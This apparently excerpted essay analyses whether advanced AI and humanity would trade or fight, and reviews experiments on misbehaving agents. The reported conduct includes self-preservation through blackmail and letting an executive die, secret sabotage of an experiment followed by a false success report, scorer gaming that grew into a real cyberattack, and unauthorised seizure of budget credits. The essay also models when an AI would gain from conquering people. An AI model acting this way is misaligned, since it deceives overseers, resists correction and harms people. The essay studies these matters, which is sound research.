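Trade would also work only if the payoffs left enough to satisfy both sides. An AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer working for people over attacking them, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer using the AI over leaving it alone. They have 5,000 to share, which is enough for both. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division would satisfy both.

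Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue when harmed, which corporations already have. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time and keep what it earned. A court could enforce a small deal like this, but not a treaty between people and AIs.

Each deal in Salib and Goldstein's model gives both sides 3 points, and they can keep making deals as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have won by a surprise attack. Trading is then the best response to a partner who trades, but attacking is still the best response to one who attacks. The rights therefore make peace possible but don't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting them while AIs are still weak, to show that people intend to keep trading.

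In the model, a deal in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would, in general, only increase the number of deals required. This is true only if the discount is tiny. If each deal counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, so attacking is still worth more. A 0.1% chance before each deal that trade will end, for example because the AI no longer needs people, has much the same effect. Trade is worth more only if the discount is below 0.06% per deal, but a discount that small is plausible if the two sides make thousands of deals a day.

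A more serious problem is that the model lets trade create wealth forever but treats conquest as a one-time gain. A victorious AI could invest what it had seized, build more machines and let its copies trade with one another. A fair comparison would set growth with people against growth without them, and the result again depends on whether people's resources would produce more in the AI's hands.

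Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trade have less violence between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the claim that trade gives people a reason to avoid fighting, although Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. The findings are weaker evidence about AIs, because no human group has been able to replace its trading partners with copies of itself.

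### Would property make AI a competitor?

Suleyman opposes letting AIs own assets because he expects such AIs to compete with people for resources. Salib and Goldstein take seriously the related worry that an AI could spend its earnings on chips, weapons or political influence until it no longer had a reason to keep the peace.

Their answer depends on how powerful the AI is. They argue that if it can already defeat people easily, withholding rights won't save anyone. If it is weak enough for people to control, its earnings won't make it dangerous. For AIs in between, the model predicts war in any case, so rights can at worst postpone it. They admit that a postponed war could be deadlier, because the AI might grow stronger in the meantime.

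The argument about AIs of middling power relies on the prediction that war is otherwise practically certain. If people could keep such AIs under control, or decide not to build them, giving them property could create a dangerous competitor for no benefit. The claim about weak AIs is close to true by definition, because Salib and Goldstein say that an AI that needs only some extra resources to threaten humanity probably wasn't weak. A legislator would have to tell the two kinds apart in advance, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it will be hard to know when the more dangerous kind is about to arrive.

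Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to AIs' rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence. AIs would have no right to privacy or to copy themselves freely. A court could fine an AI that owned assets, but an AI with nothing to lose would have no reason to fear a fine. Being able to fine AIs is an advantage over treating them purely as property, but it lasts only while people are strong enough to collect the fines. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest that people should also be able to wreck advanced chip production in an emergency, so that an AI would gain less by winning a war.

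Even if all this kept the peace, AIs could still outbid people for land and energy, as Suleyman fears, without breaking any law.

### Compromise while power is spread out

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, that a single AI will probably never be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects misaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights instead, then get jobs and exchange their work for property. An AI that plotted a takeover could be destroyed if it failed, and each ally it recruited would make the plot more likely to be discovered.

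In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett adds that none of this requires AIs to share human values. Simple economic models already assume people care only about themselves, and those models do not generally predict war between people who want different things. He also rejects the idea that an AI would go from nearly powerless to nearly godlike in one step. If abilities grow gradually, there may be a long period when an AI gains more from compromise than from fighting. Even so, he has put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5% if AI transforms the world this century.

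Barnett's argument is convincing for an AI that is one among many and could lose. If ten AIs each own 9% of the world's resources and people own the other 10%, seizing people's share would raise each AI's share only to 10%. If the fight destroyed more than a tenth of all resources, each AI would end up with less than it started with.

But if the ten AIs could take people's share almost without loss, the extra point would be worth having. Fearon's reasoning also applies between AIs, so they would have good reason to settle disputes with each other by agreement, and they could agree to divide what people own. Copies of one model would find this easiest because, as Salib and Goldstein note, copies with identical goals might act as a single decision-maker.

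AIs that depend on property rights might hesitate to seize human property, because a group of AIs that robs people could later rob its own weakest member. That risk could restrain some AIs, but people have often protected their own property rights while denying them to others. In the nineteenth century, American courts enforced contracts between settlers while the government forced Native Americans off their land.

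A single AI with an overwhelming advantage would not need allies. If it had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of resources, fighting would leave it with about 98% of resources on average, and people with about 1%. Both sides would still prefer a bargain in which people kept between 1% and 2%. But once people had handed over nearly everything else, they would be even less able to defend what was left, and the AI could demand half of it the following year. Unless it cared about people or still needed their work, it would have no reason to stop making such demands.

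Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to win with so little loss. It would need weapons that killed people but left factories standing, and it would have to act before anyone could destroy the chips in revenge. An engineered disease might do much of this, but an AI that still relied on people to run the factories would harm itself by using one. Barnett allows that takeover might make sense for an AI with extreme power. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about whether one AI, or several acting together, will become that much more powerful than everyone else.

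## What do present AI systems do when people stand in the way of a goal?

No AI is yet strong enough to choose between bargaining with humanity and fighting it, but researchers can give today's systems a goal, put a person or a rule in the way, and record what happens. Most of these systems are language models working as agents, meaning that a program lets the model read files, send messages and run commands, then returns the results so the model can choose its next step. These tests can show whether present systems ever treat people as an obstacle and what makes them do so more or less often, but they reveal little about what a far more powerful system would do.

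### Blackmail and a trapped executive

In the best-known experiment, "Agentic Misalignment" (Anthropic, June 2025), Aengus Lynch and his colleagues gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used the affair to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

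In another scenario, the executive was stuck in a room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could keep the emergency from being reported. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a later study of agents that conceal crimes, reports that the model often left him to die and that Lynch's team had called the scenario "highly improbable". Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, took the results as a sign that rogue AI was no longer a worry only for science fiction.

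The experimenters also varied the situation to find out what caused the harm. When nobody planned to replace the model and the company's plans agreed with the goal in its instructions, it almost never did anything harmful. Some models leaked documents when the company's plans conflicted with their goal, even with no threat of replacement. Models also sometimes resorted to blackmail when the replacement would pursue the same goal. That is hard to explain as a means to the goal, because in his list of instrumental goals Bostrom makes an exception for an agent whose copies would carry on its work.

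The scenarios were contrived. The experimenters placed the compromising email where the model would find it and left the model few other options. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. Tests may therefore understate what it would do in a real situation. But the experimenters did not control what the model believed, and it may have been more likely to state that the situation was real in runs that were already heading towards blackmail.

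This particular behaviour has since become less common. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested more recent models on the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage. The models refused to pass files to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario, they either refused or ran out of space while apparently working towards a refusal. Anthropic has also reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests.

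But these scenarios have been public since 2025. Developers can train models to behave well in them, and later models' training data may include descriptions of them, so good behaviour in them is weak evidence of how a model would behave in unfamiliar situations. *Narration-of-Thought* itself calls for harder and less public tests.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in models from six companies. In one simulation, a model that objected to an experiment at an AI laboratory secretly altered it so that it had no effect, then reported success. Several other models also interfered without permission, but nearly always told the team. In a different simulation, models did harm by obeying rather than rebelling, when they helped a company founder hide a suspicious payment from his investors.

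Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, because they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and tailored some to particular models. For the same reason, we can't tell whether such behaviour has become more common since 2025. But fixing one well-known form of it did not remove the others.

### Dilemmas on paper and in play

A simpler method is to describe a dilemma and ask the model what it would do. *The PacifAIst Benchmark* (Herrador, 2025) put 700 dilemmas to eight models. In one, an AI that runs a factory can save its workers from an explosion only by destroying its own memory. In another, an AI in charge of a power grid can meet its economic target only by cutting off homes during a heatwave. In others, the AI can hide a flaw when fixing it would make the AI safer but less efficient. Gemini 2.5 Flash put people first most often, in 90.31% of cases,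 and GPT-5 did so least often, in 79.49%.

A model may know the right answer and still not act on it, as with Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o. *ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore turns dilemmas of this kind into 150 text adventures, which a model plays one step at a time. The table gives the share of text-only games in which a judge decided the model had consistently put people first.

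| Model | People in danger, AI must sacrifice itself | People and the AI's task need the same resource | Deception would keep the AI running |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 74% | 52% |
| Qwen-Plus | 90% | 68% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 51% | 10% |

All eight models that played the text-only games did best when people were in immediate danger and worst when the models could protect themselves by deceiving people. On average, failures appeared after about five steps, so a single-question test would miss them. Many models that chose well at first made worse choices as the threat to their own survival grew.

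This agrees with Clark's argument that an AI may have more reason to weaken people's control over it than to kill them. Models seem to have learned very firmly that they should not let workers die in an explosion, but much less firmly that they should admit a flaw.

The two benchmarks rank the models' safety differently. GPT-5 came last in the first and had the best average in the second, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went from first to last. Part of the reason may be which models helped make the tests. Herrador used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft many of his dilemmas, and Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5 both to write their games and to judge the players. In each case a model from the same company scored best. Favouritism in the judging can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 also led on whether the game ended well for the people in it, a measure that needed no judge. Still, a model's score on either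 test is a poor guide to its character.

### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, studied competition among AIs rather than between AIs and people. They placed language-model agents on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple creatures compete for sugar. Every step used energy, and an agent that ran out died. Agents could gather food, share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions listed these options but gave the agents no goal, not even survival.

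With plenty of food, agents reproduced and shared. In a harsher test, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with a little energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials and the two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. The other five models, including both Claude models, never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the instructions added that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's behavior did not change.

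Masumori and Ikegami call this evidence of "genuine survival instincts", but the experiment is too small to support that claim. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that there were six trials of each kind. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials without the added sentence and one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap that large would turn up by chance about 8% of the time.

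The attacks also don't fit Omohundro's argument very well. His robot stays alive to play chess, but these agents had no goal that required them to stay alive. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models picked up survival habits from human writing, which often describes people trying to stay alive.

In a second test, the agents had the task of fetching treasure within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied, and GPT-4o-mini did so half the time. When the route crossed a poison zone, and the instructions warned that an agent stepping on it would soon die, GPT-4o and three smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini, complied only a third of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro entered the zone every time.

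### Does training for results make it worse?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching a goal, so it might also strengthen behaviours that help with many different goals. He, Li and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). They wrote 76 tasks covering six kinds of behaviour, including deception, self-copying and avoiding shutdown. In one early example, a model asked to make money began copying itself.

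In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the same tasks to follow a small version of OLMo-3 through its training. They chose this model because its developers had released snapshots from many stages. Another AI model judged whether each answer showed the behaviour in question.

| Stage of training | Share of answers showing the behaviour |
|---|---|
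| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which of two answers is preferred | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose at first, as the hypothesis predicts, and then fell to less than half of its starting level. In a larger version of the model, it started at 35.5% and ended at 22.4%. The reinforcement learning used problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, and power over people does not help solve them. Training an agent to run a business might have a different effect.

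The decline is better supported than the peak. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 88% of the final model's answers but only 55% of the answers at step 200, where random judgements would produce 50% agreement. These tasks also measure what a model writes in a single answer, which depends heavily on the wording of the request. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) used them to study how far a short added instruction can encourage or suppress the behaviour.

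### Shortcuts in ordinary work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests what agents do in undramatic situations. It uses seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, an agent has to keep a cloud service running when its budget is about to run out. The agent can reduce the service's use and ask for more money, or take credits from another team without the required approval.

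They gave each task in eight versions to ten models, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. An automatic check of the files and accounts recorded what the agent had done, so the result didn't depend on what the agent reported. After adjusting two cases by hand, they counted 86 shortcuts, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models took 57 of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

The average matters less than what changed it.

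| Change in the situation | Change in the rate of shortcuts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The official procedure cannot succeed | +15.7 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The rules are vague | +4.8 |
| The instructions call success critical | 0 |
| The instructions add existential language | −0.5 |
| A permitted shortcut no longer helps | −7.6 |

Agents took a forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure was open, and in 37 when it was blocked. One model, GLM-5.1, moved 500 credits out of another team's budget and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 met the same obstacle, reported that it was short of credits and left the task unfinished.

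No lives were at stake in these tasks, and the people in the way appeared only through their rules. The agents' shortcuts still fit the pattern of an instrumental goal, because they became more common when they were the only way to succeed and nearly disappeared when they were useless. Most of them also came after the agent had tried the official procedure. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of a long-term plan against the users.

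### Do models favour their own kind?

The picture of AI as a rival species suggests that AIs will not only break rules but also value one another above people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences by making models choose between pairs of outcomes. They gave each outcome the numerical value that best predicted these choices, then used the values to calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

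These ratios look more exact than they are. The method treats the value of saving N people from a group as roughly b + a × ln N, where b is the group's starting value and a measures how much the value rises as more people are saved. If two groups have the same a and their starting values differ by 1, then when a is 1, one person from the favoured group is worth about 2.7 from the other. When a is 0.4, the same difference makes one person worth about 12. A model that hardly distinguishes between saving ten people and saving a hundred can therefore produce a large exchange rate from a slight preference.

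The model also had to pick one of the two outcomes, with no option to rate them equal. Its choices between sentences are weak evidence of how it would treat people if it had power over them, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The result is a reason to check newer models for such preferences, but it hardly measures how much any AI values human life.

In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two products or two scientific papers, one described by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly chose the one described by AI, and did so more often than human readers. Laurito and colleagues warn that AI agents making purchases or hiring decisions could end up discriminating against people in general.

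Loyalty to other AIs probably doesn't explain why models prefer AI-written text. A loyal model would be expected to favour its own writing most, but *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which re-analysed the data, found a general preference for AI-written text and no detectable extra preference for a model's own. Models may simply have similar tastes in prose because they learned from much the same material. A shopkeeper who had an AI write her adverts would benefit from that taste as much as an AI would. One who wrote her own could still lose customers, which is another way people could lose out without any AI intending it.

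In more recent University of California experiments, reported by Fortune (2026), models acted to preserve other models. Of the findings here, this is the closest to the picture of AI as a rival species. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating how people protect those they care about, might dislike harming any other agent, or might feel "something resembling AI solidarity".

An agent that protects another model might be acting out of solidarity with AI systems or out of a general dislike of harming others. Only solidarity would support the idea of rivalry between kinds of mind, because a general dislike of harm would protect people too. Researchers could test which motive is at work by replacing the threatened model with a human colleague who is about to lose her job. If the agent does as much for her, it is not favoring AI systems over people.

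### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack that Suleyman cited as a warning hit a real company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that studies what AI agents can do, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces it to impossible tasks that had got into the test by mistake. Agents given these tasks looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check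 how they had found them. The attack grew out of their attempts to get round the check they expected. According to METR, it "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answers.

That motive fits instrumental reasoning much better than rivalry between AI and humans. The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face because they thought its computers held useful information. They would have had the same reason to attack a company owned by an AI, and no reason to attack if the scorer's workings had been public. Their tasks were also blocked, much like those in the office experiment, where agents took far more shortcuts once the official procedure could not succeed. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway, much as Omohundro expected his chess robot to break into other machines.

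The cooperation among the agents may be weaker evidence for the other side than it looks. Some agents expressed delight at discovering one another, and some ran experiments that might make them fail but would help the rest. They mostly had a practical reason to cooperate, because one trick for fooling the scorer would work for all of them. Some of those that took risks had concluded that they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose. But an agent pursuing only its own score would have had no reason to help the others at that point. The agents may have come to treat the group's success as their goal, or they may have been imitating human teamwork.

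METR's conclusion about motive is tentative. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so they left much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. A model's written reasoning may also differ from what produced its behaviour. But the agents' actions are consistent with their written reasoning, since most of the work on the message board before the attack went into fooling the scorer.

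### Four explanations

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. One chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, seemed to form sentences in sign language until his trainer, Herbert Terrace, studied the videotapes and concluded that Nim was mostly copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues find that researchers studying AI scheming repeat three mistakes from the ape research: they attribute human traits too readily, rely too much on anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what they are testing.

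The criticism applies to several of the experiments above. "Survival instinct" is too strong a term for a handful of attacks on a grid, and a chilling transcript shows that a behavior can occur, but not how often or why. One remedy is to work out what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is correct |
|---|---|
| The agent protects itself or breaks rules in order to reach a goal | It does so when this helps and stops when it doesn't |
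| The instructions are ambiguous | The behaviour disappears when the instructions are clear |
| The model is playing a part it learned from human writing | Dramatic cues matter, and the behaviour can appear when it serves no goal |
| The scenario is artificial | The behaviour is rare in ordinary tasks and absent from real life |

Ambiguous instructions explain some results well. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* tested thirteen models and found that some resisted shutdown. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined one such case, involving Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. It stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that accepting shutdown came first.

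So the model in that test had no wish to survive strong enough to override a clear order. But a model that resists only to finish its work is doing what Omohundro described, and it has a reason to resist even if it stops when ordered to. Both explanations predict that an obedient agent will follow a clear order, so the test can't distinguish them.

The office experiment separates them better. Agents took a clearly forbidden shortcut about nine times as often when the official procedure had stopped working, and confusion about the rules alone should not cause that increase. In most of the cases that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed, the agent had opened a document setting out the limits before it acted. Reminding agents of the rules still helped. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, a reminder cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4. An approved way to report being blocked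 worked just as well, so perhaps some agents cheat because they have no acceptable way to fail.

Role-play best explains behaviour that serves no goal. The starving agents on the grid had no task, and a sentence about a game seemed to change what GPT-4o did. Some models blackmailed an executive even when their successor would have carried on their work. They had little to gain from this, but a threatened machine that turns on its owner is a very familiar character. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also argues that what models read about AI shapes how they behave. Role-play explains the office experiment less well, because calling success critical and adding existential language made no difference there. A system that is role-playing can still do harm, since an agent that plays a blackmailer with access to real email sends somebody a real threat.

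Artificial scenarios can explain why the rates are so high in some experiments. The 96% blackmail rate comes from a story written to invite blackmail, and in everyday tasks most models rarely break rules. Some models also suspect that they are in a test, although Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of this in only 11 of their 1,680 runs. But artificial scenarios can't explain all of the behaviour. Although the attack on Hugging Face began in a test, its target was a real company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

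The office experiment and the Hugging Face attack are therefore good evidence that models pursue goals, which in those cases were an assigned task or a score. The evidence that present models want to survive for its own sake is much weaker. Researchers can test for this by giving an agent a task that it can complete only by destroying itself. An agent that values survival only as a means should go ahead, while one that values it as an end should hesitate. The poison zone came close to such a test. GPT-4o usually stayed out of it, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked in every time.

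## Does describing AI as a rival make conflict more likely?

Developers first train a language model to predict how text continues. In this stage, called pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of writing, some of it about AI. In a story where an AI discovers that engineers plan to shut it down, few novelists would have the AI help them. When developers later tell the model that it is an AI assistant, it may act the way AIs usually act in its training text. Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. If he is right, writing about hostile AI could help produce it.

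### Teaching models about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues report what they call the first controlled test of the idea. They compared four small language models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed the text that mentioned AI or sinister machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which was about 9% of the pretraining text.

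The remaining two models got the ordinary text plus about 1% new material, which other AI models had written as news articles, research papers, stories and other documents. This material described AIs facing high-stakes decisions, with the AIs choosing badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. The bad action served an instrumental goal, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues held back the other 1,503 to test whether the documents also affected the models' choices in situations they didn't cover.

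| Training text | Bad choices in situations the documents covered | Bad choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% added about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Bad examples had a much smaller effect than good ones. They raised the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51% in the situations they covered and didn't raise it in others, while good examples lowered it by more than thirty percentage points in both. Perhaps the ordinary text already contained so many hostile AIs that a few more made little difference. Both 45% and 51% are close to the 50% a model would get by guessing between two answers, so they don't show a strong leaning towards bad behaviour.

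Removing text about AI also helped, but this is weak evidence that hostile stories in particular do harm, because the filter removed dull articles about AI as well as frightening ones. The filtered model may have learned too little about AI to recognize what made the bad option appealing.

After pretraining, developers normally train a model further to make it helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, and the benefit of good examples lasted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose pretraining included good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained only on ordinary text. After the further training, the model whose pretraining included bad examples also chose badly less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model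 was exposed to it early on. When they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm could last.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to the models people use. The models in the experiment had 6.9 billion connection weights, far fewer than the leading systems, and were too weak to carry out long tasks. The questions therefore measured which action a model would pick from a list, which is weak evidence of what it would do with access to someone's email. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance. They also left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use to improve reasoning. They cite other research suggesting that the influence of pretraining grows with a model's size, but the effect on a much larger model can't be calculated from these results.

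These results don't mean people should stop writing about dangerous AI. Many of the good examples described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so a model can be trained on text about the danger and still learn to behave well. Developers can also add good examples with little effort. Adding them in only the last 1% of pretraining reduced the rate of bad choices after further training to 15.2%, almost as low as the 13.2% from adding them throughout. The models' scores on general ability tests fell by two to four percentage points.

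### Manifestos on Moltbook

Some observers thought they were watching AIs turn against people on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. The site works much like Reddit, with posts, comments and votes. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that agents register through software and that linking an account to a human operator is optional. Within days, manifestos against humanity appeared on the site, including one from an account called "evil" that urged a total purge, and screenshots spread widely.

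It was less clear who had written them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that every participant is an AI. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) says only that the site restricts people at the interface and that agents "may operate autonomously". A person could tell an agent to write a manifesto, or use the agent's password to post one directly. The security company Wiz, which found the site's database open to anyone in early February, reported that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents and that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI.

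This doesn't establish who wrote any particular manifesto. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces one post that mocked the genre, claiming that the manifestos and musings about consciousness all appeared "during your human's off-hours", but a person could have written that post too.

The manifestos were not typical of the site, whoever wrote them. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 137,000 posts from the site over nine days and found that friendly sentiment towards humans outweighed hostile sentiment by 21 to 1. If people elsewhere shared each hostile post 21 times as often as each friendly one, half of what they saw would be hostile.

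*MoltNet* (2026), which covers about 148,000 agents over a month, reports that hostile early posts led to more conflict in the replies, but that the agents rarely escalated and tended to drop out of the conversation. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the agents were doing little more than imitating how people behave online. A model trained on a lot of Reddit posts will probably write similar posts on a similar site, and declarations of machine rebellion are a familiar kind of text.

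Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that AIs want to get rid of people. It does show how the loop could work, because the manifestos and the news stories about them are now on the web, where later models may learn from them. Going by Tice's results, a few more such texts would probably have little effect.

### When both sides would prefer peace

Stories about rivalry might also cause conflict by making each side afraid of the other. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder might shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar might shoot because he expects him to think that.

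In a simple game with made-up numbers, whether it makes sense to attack depends on how much each side fears being attacked. If both sides wait, each gets 3. If only one strikes, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both strike, each gets 1. In Salib and Goldstein's game, each side did better by attacking no matter what the other did, but here neither side has any reason to attack if it trusts the other not to.

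Let q be the chance that the other side will strike. Waiting is worth 3(1 − q) on average, and striking is worth 2(1 − q) + q = 2 − q. Waiting is better only if q is below one half. Two sides that both prefer peace will therefore fight if each thinks the other is more likely than not to strike.

When a surprise attack would be devastating, much less fear of one is enough to make striking first the better choice. If the payoff from being struck while waiting is −7 instead of 0, waiting is better only if q, the chance that the other side strikes, is below one in nine. A story that raised each side's estimate of q from 5% to 15% would then start a war, even if the story was false.

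An AI could have a reason to strike first without feeling afraid, but it would need a goal that people could set back, some expectation of what they will do, and an attack worth trying. Present systems mostly lack such an attack because they have little chance of winning. The experiment by Tice and colleagues tested how models think an AI will behave, so it doesn't show how they expect people to treat an AI.

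The model also fits AI badly because an AI has little uncertainty about whether it will be retired. A state can only guess whether its neighbour will attack, but companies routinely retire old AI models, so they can hardly reassure an AI that this will never happen to it. They could make retirement less of a loss, and Lawfare reports that Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models. Preserving the weights would matter to an agent that wanted to exist in some form, but not to Omohundro's chess robot, whose goal is to play chess, which it can't do in storage.

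The game may describe AI companies better than it describes AIs. Each company might prefer that they all slow down, yet race ahead because it expects the others to. Suleyman called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and said it was time for the laboratories to coordinate, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. Talk of a rival intelligence that somebody will build anyway makes such coordination harder. Some companies, however, may prefer winning the race to a general slowdown.

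People can train AI, which is an advantage no state has over its neighbour. They can try to make an AI that expects to get on with people, or one that has no interests to defend. Anthropic leans towards the first approach and Microsoft has chosen the second.

### Two ways to tell a model what it is

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train Claude, says that Claude need not think of humans and AIs as opposing camps, since Claude came out of the record of human civilisation. It also ranks not undermining human oversight above acting ethically, in case training has given Claude bad values without anyone noticing. Claude is supposed to accept this even when it is confident that it knows better. If the training works, that would rule out Clark's example of an AI that manipulates its overseers for everyone else's good, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always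 match the document.

Anthropic says it does not want "blind obedience" from Claude. Claude may refuse to do something it considers seriously wrong, even when Anthropic asks, but it should not lie or sabotage anything to stop people from correcting it.

Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for comment in September 2026. The company wants its models to be subordinate to people and to have no goals beyond those of their users, their operators and the code of conduct, according to Expansión's *Microsoft pone límite a sus futuros modelos de IA* (2026). A model working on its own would have an agreed stopping point and could not restart without permission. Microsoft declares that its models are not conscious. They should also not claim feelings, motivations or rights, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.

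Some of Microsoft's rules address failures found in experiments. If a model can't finish a task without breaking a rule, it is supposed to fail the task, as GPT-5.5 did in the office experiment when it ran short of credits. Microsoft also forbids its models to communicate with other AIs in ways that people can't follow. This rule would make it easier to notice a group of agents planning something on a hidden message board.

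Despite their argument, neither company wants a model that resists being switched off. They disagree about whether to tell a model that it might have interests, and about how much it should rely on its own judgement.

Suleyman fears that a model told it might have interests will resist control. In Mint's *Why AI developers should not create systems trained to claim human attributes*, he points to passages where Anthropic wonders what compensation Claude might deserve and what kind of consent it has given to its role. Metz reports that agents, mostly built on Anthropic's technology, have been emailing sympathetic philosophers to discuss their own consciousness. One would expect this if Suleyman is right about the training, although the agents' operators may have influenced the emails, as on Moltbook.

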